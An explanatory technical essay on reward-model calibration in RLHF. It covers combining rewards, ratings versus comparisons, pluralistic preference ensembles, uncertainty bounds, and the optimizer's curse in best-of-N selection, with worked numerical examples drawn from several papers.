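Developers often train separate reward models for separate qualities and add up their scores. If each score is the logarithm of a probability, the sum has a clear meaning, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities:

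$$\log P(\text{helpful}) + \log P(\text{harmless}) = \log P(\text{helpful and harmless})$$

The equation requires the two judgements to be independent for any given prompt and response. Across responses, helpful ones may still be harmful more often than others.

Wang and colleagues show the difference this makes by comparing two responses. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities. The second does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Raw log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses, because the second's very high score on one quality makes up for its poor score on the other. But the first has an 81% probability of being good in both respects, and the second only 45%. With transformed rewards and β = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 1.8.

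Best-of-N gives a cleaner test of this idea than PPO. Transforming a single reward leaves the order of responses to a prompt unchanged, so any gain from best-of-N must come from how the rewards combine. The researchers counted how often the selected response scored above the reference policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With up to 191 samples, selecting by the sum of transformed rewards achieved this more often than selecting by the best weighted sum of raw rewards they found.

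The independence assumption can still fail. If one factual error makes an annotator call a response both unhelpful and harmful, multiplying the probabilities counts the same defect twice. If the two judgements always agree and each is favourable 90% of the time, the probability that both are favourable is 90%, but multiplying gives 81%.

### Ratings against comparisons

The most direct way to learn levels is to have annotators rate individual responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and also compared the two responses to each prompt. (This Nvidia team is not the one behind the log-sigmoid transformation.) This let them train reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses.

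| Training data and method | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, after extrapolating the change in the model's weights | 94.1 |

Using ratings therefore did not reduce pairwise accuracy here. The small differences among the top scores are weak evidence, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score.

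The rating model's scores typically stayed between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), whereas the final combined model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.50 to 2.654. A response that the combined model scored at −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. That model had started out as the rating model, so the later training on comparisons evidently destroyed the 0-to-4 scale. The researchers recommend rating models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and say that Bradley-Terry models can only pick the best among responses to the same prompt.

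They call the rating model "well-calibrated", by which they mean that its scores stay within a range with known meanings. They give no ECE for it, and a model that predicted 3 for responses with an average rating of 2 would also stay within the range. An average rating also isn't the probability that a response is good, since a response can average 2 if every annotator gave it 2 or if half gave it 4 and half gave it 0.

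Comparisons also picked up differences that ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparison form had a "neither response is valid" option, which could have separated the two prompts in the earlier example. The guidelines illustrate this option with two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. The researchers excluded these judgements from the preference data, which makes sense for learning which response is better but discards information about how good the responses are.

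### Ordinal probabilities

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. It reads these from the probabilities with which a language model would write each digit as its rating. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the ratings of two responses. The predicted preference probability is the chance that A's rating is higher:

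$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} P(s_A = s)\,P(s_B < s)$$

Training on this formula alone does not determine where on the scale the ratings fall. If both responses have all their probability on ratings 1 to 3, shifting both up to 7 to 9 does not change the formula's value. The second version of the model therefore also uses labels of bad, normal or good for single responses. Its training pushes the probability for a bad response towards ratings 1 to 3, for a normal one towards 4 to 6, and for a good one towards 7 to 9.

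The researchers measured calibration on RewardBench by summing the probabilities within each of these three tiers and comparing the sums with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The accuracy they report alongside the ECE is apparently the share of responses placed in the right tier.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy in the calibration test | Pairwise score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, apparently without reward training | 26.7% | 69.6% | not reported |
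| Trained on comparisons | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3 |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9 |

Adding quality labels halved the calibration error but lowered the pairwise score by 2.4 points. A developer choosing between the two trained models by pairwise score would have picked the less well calibrated one. On a benchmark of verifiable tasks such as mathematics and coding, however, the labels raised the pairwise score from 66.1 to 67.3.

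Training on comparisons reduced the ECE, perhaps surprisingly. The likely reason is that the prompt defines the scores (1–3 is bad, 4–6 normal and 7–9 good), so the language model already had some information about the levels before it was trained on any pairs.

The baseline is not a Bradley-Terry model, so the figures do not show how one would have performed. The low ECE may also partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied the initial training labels and helped verify the test labels.

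A role-playing test in the same paper illustrates why the level of a score matters. Six experts labelled the role-play data, and each question had between five and ten responses. With the best reward model, the top-scoring response was good for 55.8% of the questions and bad for 40.7%. Some questions may have had no good response, and a rule that always returns the top-scoring response would still return one for those questions.

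### Users' reactions as labels

Ratings are expensive, so *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from ordinary conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and classified it as a rejection, a correction, positive engagement, explicit satisfaction or no clear reaction. The researchers dropped the unclear cases, which left about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

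Their reward model estimates three probabilities for each response, that its level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected level:

$$r(x,y_{\text{resp}}) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6.

The paper reports an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. The researchers first applied Platt scaling, which they fitted on half of the test data. These figures measure preference calibration, which is how well the gap between two scores predicts which response is better. They don't show whether a score of 2.6 means the same thing on every prompt.

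Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that question. It used 948 responses from different conversations, instead of the usual matched pairs, and measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction. *WildReward* did clearly better than reward models trained on comparisons, so its scores are more comparable across prompts. But the measure, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on order, so a model could do well even if every probability were wrong. The test labels also came from the same kind of automatic classification as the training labels.

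There is also a selection effect. In an initial sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear reaction, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The later categories were broader, but the model still learns from the users who react, and their reactions may not reflect how satisfied users are in general.

### Reward models for partial solutions

For problems with a checkable answer, developers don't need to ask for anyone's opinion. A step-level reward model scores a partial solution after each step. In one version, the score is the probability that continuing from that step will lead to the correct final answer. A developer can estimate the true probability by having a language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

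Absolute calibration matters here because the score can determine how many more attempts to make. If each continuation succeeds with probability 0.5, four attempts give at least a 90% chance of one success. If the true probability is only 0.1, four attempts give a 34% chance, and reaching 90% takes 22. Sampling would therefore stop far too early if the reward model predicted 0.5 when the true probability was 0.1, even if it ranked every partial solution correctly.

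The probability also depends on which model continues the solution. A weaker language model will succeed less often from the same step, so scores calibrated for a strong model will be too high for a weak one.

### Who decides what counts as good

Most requests have no answer key, so annotators must decide how good a response has to be to count as "good", and they will draw the line in different places. Suppose all the lenient annotators and none of the strict ones would approve a response. Its probability of being good is 50% if the two groups are equally large, but 20% if four in five annotators are strict. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem when the two groups rank responses alike, because each annotator's leniency affects both responses equally.

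The *WildReward* data show how much the definition of a good response can matter. Users often reacted angrily when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the data, that had counted such refusals as bad. The corrections raised the share of test pairs with sensitive prompts in which their smaller model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless prompts, where the helpful response was the right choice, they lowered its accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

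One reply is to set the threshold with a reference response, as in the log-sigmoid method. Annotators then only have to compare responses with the reference, so their leniency cancels out again. Someone still has to choose the reference, but people can inspect and argue about a specific response more easily than an abstract standard. To support decisions such as refusing to answer, the reference has to be a barely acceptable response, not just a response at some percentile of the model's outputs.

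Clear instructions can also help annotators agree. In the HelpSteer2 data, agreement on helpfulness ratings was 0.791, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on comparisons was 0.489, and rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and pairs with no clear winner. Annotators therefore still disagree when asked for comparisons, at least when they also report how strong their preference is.

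In the ordinal paper, using different boundaries between the tiers changed the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test changed the numbers that represented bad, normal and good without changing which responses received those labels, and it measured accuracy rather than calibration.

Keeping several thresholds is more useful. If a model outputs the probabilities of exceeding levels 1, 2 and 3, a medical service can require level 4 and a brainstorming tool can accept level 2, without retraining. Averaging the probabilities into one score removes this choice. A response that is certain to be at level 2 and one that is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3 get the same score because their average level is 2, but only the second has any chance of reaching level 3.

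## The view that one score per response is not enough

The three views so far all use a single score per response. A fourth view is that one score is often not enough. If groups of people rank responses in conflicting ways, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the preference probabilities. A score also does not show how little evidence supports it when labels are scarce.

### Three groups and three responses

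Suppose 50% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80%, and A beats C 50%. If Bradley-Terry scores fit the first two rates, the odds of A beating C are the product of the other two odds, 7/3 × 4, which gives a probability of about 90% instead of 50%. Training on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair produces compromise scores that match none of the three rates.

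| Pair | Share of annotators | Scores fitted to the first two pairs | Scores fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| A over C | 50% | 90% | 67% |

Every prediction in the last column is wrong by about 17 percentage points. More labels would not help, and neither would temperature scaling, because the rescaled scores would still be Bradley-Terry scores. Each annotator ranks the responses consistently, and the conflict appears only when their rankings are pooled.

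Three reward functions can match all three frequencies.

| Reward function | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The support for one response over another is the total weight of the functions that score it higher. The first and third functions score A above B, which gives 0.7. The first and second score B above C, which gives 0.8, and only the first scores A above C.

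Even this method cannot match every set of frequencies. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their frequencies can total at most 200% under any mixture of such rankings. Here they total exactly 200%. If annotators preferred A to B 75% of the time and the other frequencies stayed the same, no mixture would fit.

### What a single score learns from a mixed population

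Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model with a single Bradley-Terry score per response learns from such a population. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, it is the annotator's group, but it can also be the instructions the annotator followed or a momentary lapse of judgement.

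They prove that the scores order responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses. In the example, this is 60% for A, 55% for B and 35% for C. (Including each response's comparison with itself, counted as a tie, doesn't affect the order.) The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

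The social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a short proof. At the lowest loss, a small change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which for a set of m responses requires

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) \;=\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the average predicted chance that response a wins, and the right side is the average observed chance. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The fitted scores match each response's observed average even though their prediction for every pair is wrong. For A, the predictions of 53% and 67% average to the observed 60%.

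That average depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the developer adds a close paraphrase of C that annotators treat exactly like C. B beats both versions 80% of the time, so its average rises to 63%, while A's falls to 57%. B now scores higher than A, although no annotator's preferences have changed. The survey reports a proof that Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The three reward functions predict 70% for A over B with or without the paraphrase.

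Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If including the information changes utility by +10 for 20% of users and by −1 for the other 80%, it raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of users prefer a response without it, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

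The scores rank responses by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, no method can always recover the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it has.

### Pairwise-calibrated ensembles

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn the idea behind the three functions into a general method. An ensemble consists of k reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Its predicted preference probability is the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher:

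$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

If $p^*$ is the true share of annotators who prefer the first response, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

with the average taken over prompts and over pairs of responses from the reference policy. This is stricter than preference calibration, because errors on different pairs cannot cancel, so Model 3 from the earlier example would fail.

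The definition uses only the order of each function's scores, so it does not measure preference strength. Its probabilities come from disagreement between functions, while a Bradley-Terry model gets them from the size of score differences.

An ensemble with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated if each annotator's choices followed a fixed reward function, but it would be far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) functions are enough for an error of ε. They consider drawing k annotators at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. For a pair on which a share p of all annotators prefer the first response, the share among the k drawn has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one possible draw has an error no larger than that.

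Since ε is a squared error, a typical error of 10 percentage points means ε = 0.01, which requires 25 functions. Halving the typical error to 5 points requires 100 functions. This bound is for the worst case, and the example above needs only three functions to eliminate the error.

The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but developers cannot use it to build one because they never see the annotators' reward functions. For a single prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for a perfect ensemble, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find them unless P = NP, even if the developer knows every preference frequency exactly.

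Different populations of annotators can also produce the same pairwise frequencies. Every pair splits 50 to 50 if half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, or if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But half the first population likes A best, and nobody in the second does. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still be wrong about how many people would choose a response from a set of three.

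### Outliers and limited data

A calibrated ensemble might contain some functions with extreme rankings. Halpern and colleagues define a function's disagreement score as the chance that it and a random annotator rank a random pair of responses differently. For any c of at least 2, they call a function an outlier if its score exceeds c times the lowest achievable score plus (c + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers have at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight. Removing them requires no new labels and raises the root mean squared error by at most 1/(c − 1).

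Suppose the best possible function disagrees with annotators 2% of the time and the ensemble's typical error is 1 percentage point. With c = 11, a function is an outlier if it disagrees with annotators more than 34% of the time. These outliers have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them leaves a typical error of at most 11 percentage points.

The result is much weaker when annotators often disagree. If even the best reward function disagrees with annotators 37% of the time, a value of c above 2.7 puts the threshold above 100%, so nothing can count as an outlier. With smaller values of c, the theorem allows outliers to have more than half the weight. The theorem therefore gives the least protection against extreme reward functions on contested questions, where they are the greatest worry.

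If n annotators judge each pair, the observed share who prefer a given response differs by chance from the true share p, which adds p(1 − p)/n to an ensemble's expected squared error. With four annotators and a true share of 70%, even a perfect ensemble would appear to have an error of 0.0525 on average. This addition is the same for every ensemble, so the one with the lowest expected error on the observed shares also has the lowest expected error on the true shares.

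Halpern and colleagues also bound how much the measured error can differ from its expected value. The number of comparisons needed grows a little faster than k times a measure of how flexible the reward functions are, which favours small ensembles. The bound is too loose to guide data collection. For eight linear reward functions on 4,096 features, it requires roughly 12 billion pairs to guarantee that the measured error is within 0.1 of its expected value.

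### Experiments with small ensembles

Halpern and colleagues build ensembles by training one reward model at a time. The first learns from the observed preference shares, and each later model learns from the errors that remain. For example, if the first model always favours A over B and 70% of annotators agree, the remaining error is −0.3. After training each later model, the researchers choose new weights for the whole ensemble. This procedure is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the small ensemble that the theorem shows to exist.

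They trained ensembles of eight models, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets. In one of these, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are ten existing reward models. They compared the ensembles with an ideal single model that always picks the majority's choice, so its predictions are all 0 or 1. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than this ideal model on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

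This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% for a contested pair. Even a model that always predicts 50% can have a lower error. If a share p of annotators is in the majority, the squared error is (1 − p)² for the ideal voter and (p − 0.5)² for the constant prediction. The constant prediction's error minus the ideal voter's is p − 0.75, so the constant prediction has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%.

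| Dataset | Pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average majority | Error of always predicting 50%, minus error of the ideal voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | +0.09 |

So beating the ideal voter on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 does not show that an ensemble has learned anything about who prefers what. The result for the Reddit summaries is better evidence. The paper doesn't compare the ensemble with a single Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference shares, which would be the most useful comparison. The experiments therefore don't show how often conflicts like the one among the three groups matter in real data.

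To check whether the models in an ensemble differed from one another, the researchers had each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, with the greatest similarity for the Reddit summaries. Low similarity is ambiguous, because a badly trained model that ranks responses at random would also differ from the others. In one published example, five models chose answers to the question of whether the Bible is based on facts. All five answers were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in emphasis and length.

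### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model may predict 50% because it has strong evidence that people are evenly split between two responses, or because it has too little evidence to predict which one they prefer. With one score per response, the score difference is zero in both cases, but more labels would change the prediction only in the second.

The variance of a label separates the two. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the reward model's unknown parameters. Then

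$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\text{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

The total variance of a predicted preference has two parts. One is uncertainty about the preference probability, which more data can reduce. The other is disagreement that would remain even if the probability were known. A prediction of 50% always has a total variance of 0.25. All of it comes from disagreement if the model assigns all its probability to an even split between A and B, and all of it comes from uncertainty if the model assigns equal probability to everyone preferring A and everyone preferring B.

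Ensembles can address either problem, but what their members represent depends on the problem. In a pairwise-calibrated ensemble, each function represents a share of the annotators, and the functions should keep differing however much data there is. In an ensemble meant to measure ignorance, each member estimates the same reward function, so the members should converge as data accumulate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take another approach to disagreement. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, and one version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses, with hidden context accounting for the rest. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness data, but only 0.53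 for one trained on both. The combined model had no information about which instructions the annotators had followed, so the lower share suggests that the method can detect a mixture of objectives.

Normal distributions still can't reproduce the three-group example if the model draws each response's score independently. A 70% preference for A over B means that A has a higher mean than B, and an 80% preference for B over C means that B has a higher mean than C. A therefore has a higher mean than C, so the model must predict a preference of more than 50% for A over C.

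### Bounds on a preference probability

*RewardUQ* tests four methods of measuring a reward model's ignorance. Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty.

- The first trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and uses the spread of their scores.
- The second trains eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust every layer of the language model.
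- The third uses the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO and recomputes it 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the network's final representation.
- The fourth fits a single linear layer to a frozen language model's output and estimates a probability distribution over the layer's weights.

The score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty gives upper and lower bounds on the score. Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, each with a margin of 0.5. The score difference of 0.8 predicts that 69% of annotators prefer A. The lowest plausible score for A and the highest for B give a lower bound of 45% on that percentage, and the reverse gives an upper bound of 86%.

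Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can make these bounds misleading. If one network scores A and B at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 6 and 5, both predict a 73% chance that A is preferred, but the two scores for each response differ by 5, which suggests high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its first two methods with a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero.

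Calibration of the bounds means that the observed frequencies do not fall outside them. For the upper bounds, sorted into M bins, the error is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\text{freq}(B_m)-\text{upper}(B_m),\,0\big)$$

where $\text{upper}(B_m)$ is the average upper bound in bin m. Only frequencies above the bound add to the error. The error for lower bounds is the same when every pair appears in both orders. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have no error and would be useless. So the framework also ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, where "confident" means that the two responses' score ranges do not overlap.

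The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench. The linear layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose model, these two methods did worse than the other two, which depend less on the starting point because they also train the language model.

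Starting from reward-trained models helped partly because they had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

The error of the bounds was typically below 0.04, and below 0.01 for two representative models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. However, it rose sharply for the 20 small networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. The low errors are also partly a result of selection, because the researchers first screened out training settings whose bound error exceeded 0.01 on validation data. They did not use the bounds to train policies, so the results do not show whether better bounds lead to better responses. (Other work uses ensembles to limit over-optimisation of the reward.)

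### One policy or several

One objection to keeping several reward functions is that a policy must still act on one aggregate. A user who asks a question usually wants one answer, and choosing that answer settles the disagreement. Averaging the three functions in the example gives scores of 2.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.7 for C, which is again a single score per response. The average is also not well defined, because pairwise calibration does not fix the scale of each function. Multiplying the second function's scores by ten changes no vote but puts B first in the average.

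Halpern and colleagues reply that a developer can train a separate policy for each reward function and combine the policies when someone uses the system. The system can show several answers, merge them into one, pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or choose a policy with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose each policy in the example always writes the response its function scores highest. Random choice then preserves variety over many requests, but it gives users their favourite response 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if the system always writes A. Matching each user to the right policy would give everyone their favourite, but this requires knowing what each function stands for. That can't be learned from the training data, which contain no information about who made each choice.

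The policies may also fail to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, the first policy would choose A over B only 73% of the time. On average, the three policies would choose A 55% of the time, although the ensemble correctly predicts 70%. With β = 0.1, the average is almost exactly 70%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their definition describes training with a light penalty, and they chose it partly because it is easier to analyse.

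Each additional reward function adds compute and maintenance. Eight reward functions require training eight reward models and then eight policies. The developer has to store and maintain all eight policies, and showing or merging their answers takes eight times as much generation per request. The experiments avoided most of this by using best-of-100 instead of policy training, so they do not show how well a set of trained policies would work.

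A less demanding alternative is to train one policy directly on preference probabilities, without reducing them to scores. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses would win at least half the time against any other policy's. Suppose the three groups were 45%, 30% and 25% of the population. A would then beat B 70% of the time, B would beat C 75% of the time, and C would beat A 55% of the time. With no KL penalty, the resulting policy would produce A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. This policy still aggregates the groups' preferences, but it doesn't force the three responses into a single order.

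Reproducing every disagreement among annotators is not always desirable. If 30% of annotators miss an error in a proof, a pairwise-calibrated ensemble gives 30% of its weight to reward functions that favour the wrong proof. Its training data contain only votes, so it cannot tell mistakes from differences in values. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the range of opinion.

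## Whether estimates of expected utility need calibrated scores

Developers also use reward scores to judge whole policies. They sample responses from a policy, score them and compare the mean score with another policy's mean or with the cost of running the policy. If the scores were utilities, this mean would estimate the policy's expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible responses, weighted by their probabilities.

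### Why an average needs more than an order

Suppose every response from policy 1 scores 1, while policy 2's responses score 4 half the time and −1 the other half. Policy 2 has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1. If the score of 4 were 2 instead, the three kinds of response would keep their order and best-of-N would make the same choices, but policy 2's mean would fall to 0.5, below policy 1's.

Knowing the scores exactly doesn't settle the matter, because the ranking also depends on what the developer averages.

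| Measure | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Win rate against a response that scores 0 | 73% | 63% |
| Win rate against the other policy | 46% | 54% |

The logistic curve flattens at high scores. Against the response that scores 0, raising a score from 1 to 4 increases the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 46 points. Policy 1 therefore does better against this response, but it loses to policy 2 when the two are compared directly.

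Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that the mean score is a kind of win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it equals the average log-odds of beating a fixed opponent, plus a constant. The ordinary win rate averages the probabilities instead. Comparisons alone give no reason to prefer one average to the other. Both are highest for a policy that always produces the highest-scoring response, but they can rank any two imperfect policies differently.

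### From log-odds to utility

Even when a reward model's score differences match the preference frequencies exactly, they are log-odds, not differences in utility. Policy 2 has the higher mean score because the gain from 1 to 4 counts one and a half times as much as the loss from 1 to −1, but preference frequencies measure only how reliably people choose the better response in each case.

A further assumption is needed to turn log-odds into utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes the usual one for each user i:

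$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(c\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)]\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's utility and c is a positive constant. If all users have the same utilities, and c is the same for every pair and every prompt, then the calibrated score equals c times the utility plus a constant that can differ between prompts. These constants cancel when a developer compares two policies on the same prompts, so the policy with the higher mean score also has the higher mean utility.

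The constant c will vary if some pairs are harder to judge than others. Users' utilities also differ. Suppose c is 1 and receiving A instead of B raises utility by 4 for half the users and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The average gain is 1.5, but users prefer A 63% of the time, so the calibrated score difference is 0.51. If the first group gained 40 instead of 4, the average gain would be 19.5, but the score difference would rise only to 0.55.

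A developer could test the assumption that scores behave like utilities by offering people gambles, since decision theory defines utilities by choices between gambles. For instance, people could choose between an assistant whose responses always score 1 and one whose responses score 4 or −1 with equal probability. If people consistently prefer the option with the higher mean score, the scores behave like utilities.

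### The averaging property

Calibration gives a firmer guarantee when the outcome of a single response is measurable. Let Y be that outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be the score. Suppose that the average outcome at each score equals the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

For outcomes of 0 or 1, this is absolute calibration. Averaging both sides over the scores gives

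$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big] = \mathbb{E}[S]$$

so the mean score equals the mean outcome. The errors on individual responses can be large, but they cancel.

The same argument covers any selection that looks only at the score. Let a(S) be the probability of keeping a response with score S. Once S is known, a(S) is a fixed number, so

$$\mathbb{E}[a(S)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}\big[a(S)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big] = \mathbb{E}[a(S)\,S]$$

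Dividing both sides by $\mathbb{E}[a(S)]$, the share of responses kept, shows that the mean score of the kept responses equals their mean outcome. If half of them score 0.6 and half score 0.9, then 75% of them are good. Squaring the scores would keep the ranking but lower the predicted share of good responses to 58.5%.

The guarantee can fail when the selection uses anything besides the score. Suppose half of the responses that score 0.5 are long and half are short, and 70% of the short ones are good but only 30% of the long ones. Half of all these responses are good, so the score of 0.5 is calibrated. A policy that writes only the long ones still has a mean score of 0.5, but only 30% of its responses are good.

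Best-of-N can also break the guarantee, even though it selects by score alone, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common. Responses to easy prompts score 0.9 or 0.5, equally often, and responses to hard prompts score 0.5 or 0.1, equally often. Responses that score 0.9 are good 90% of the time, and those that score 0.1 are good 10% of the time. A response that scores 0.5 is good 70% of the time on an easy prompt and 30% on a hard one, so that score is correct on average. With a large N, the selected responses score 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones. Their mean score is 0.7, but only 60% are good. Calibrating the scores separately for every prompt would remove the error but require far more labels.

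### The optimizer's curse

When an option is chosen because it has the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose the true values of a policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Error accounts for half the variance of the scores, so responses with a score of s have an average true value of s/2. The highest-scoring response therefore has an average true value of only 1.09.

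The raw score is unbiased, since the errors average zero for responses of any given true value. But it isn't calibrated, because responses that score 2 have an average true value of 1. Halving every score calibrates it.

| | Raw scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value of the chosen response | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Average true value of the chosen response | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Average shortfall from the best of the ten | 0.45 | 0.45 |

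Halving the scores corrects the prediction without changing the choice. The shortfall in the last row is the regret. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker selects, not on that option's estimated value. A developer who has already decided to use best-of-10 therefore gains nothing from halving the scores.

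The prediction matters when the developer compares it with something outside the ranking. If drawing the nine extra samples uses resources worth the equivalent of 1.5, best-of-10 appears worthwhile under the raw scores, but the halved scores show that it isn't.

Calibration can also change which response is chosen if some scores are more reliable than others. With the same distribution of true values, a score of 2.0 with an error variance of 1 corresponds to an expected value of 1.0. A score of 1.8 with an error variance of 0.25 corresponds to 1.44, so the response with the lower score has the higher expected value. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards its prior average by an amount that depends on the estimate's reliability. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how well the developer estimates the variances.

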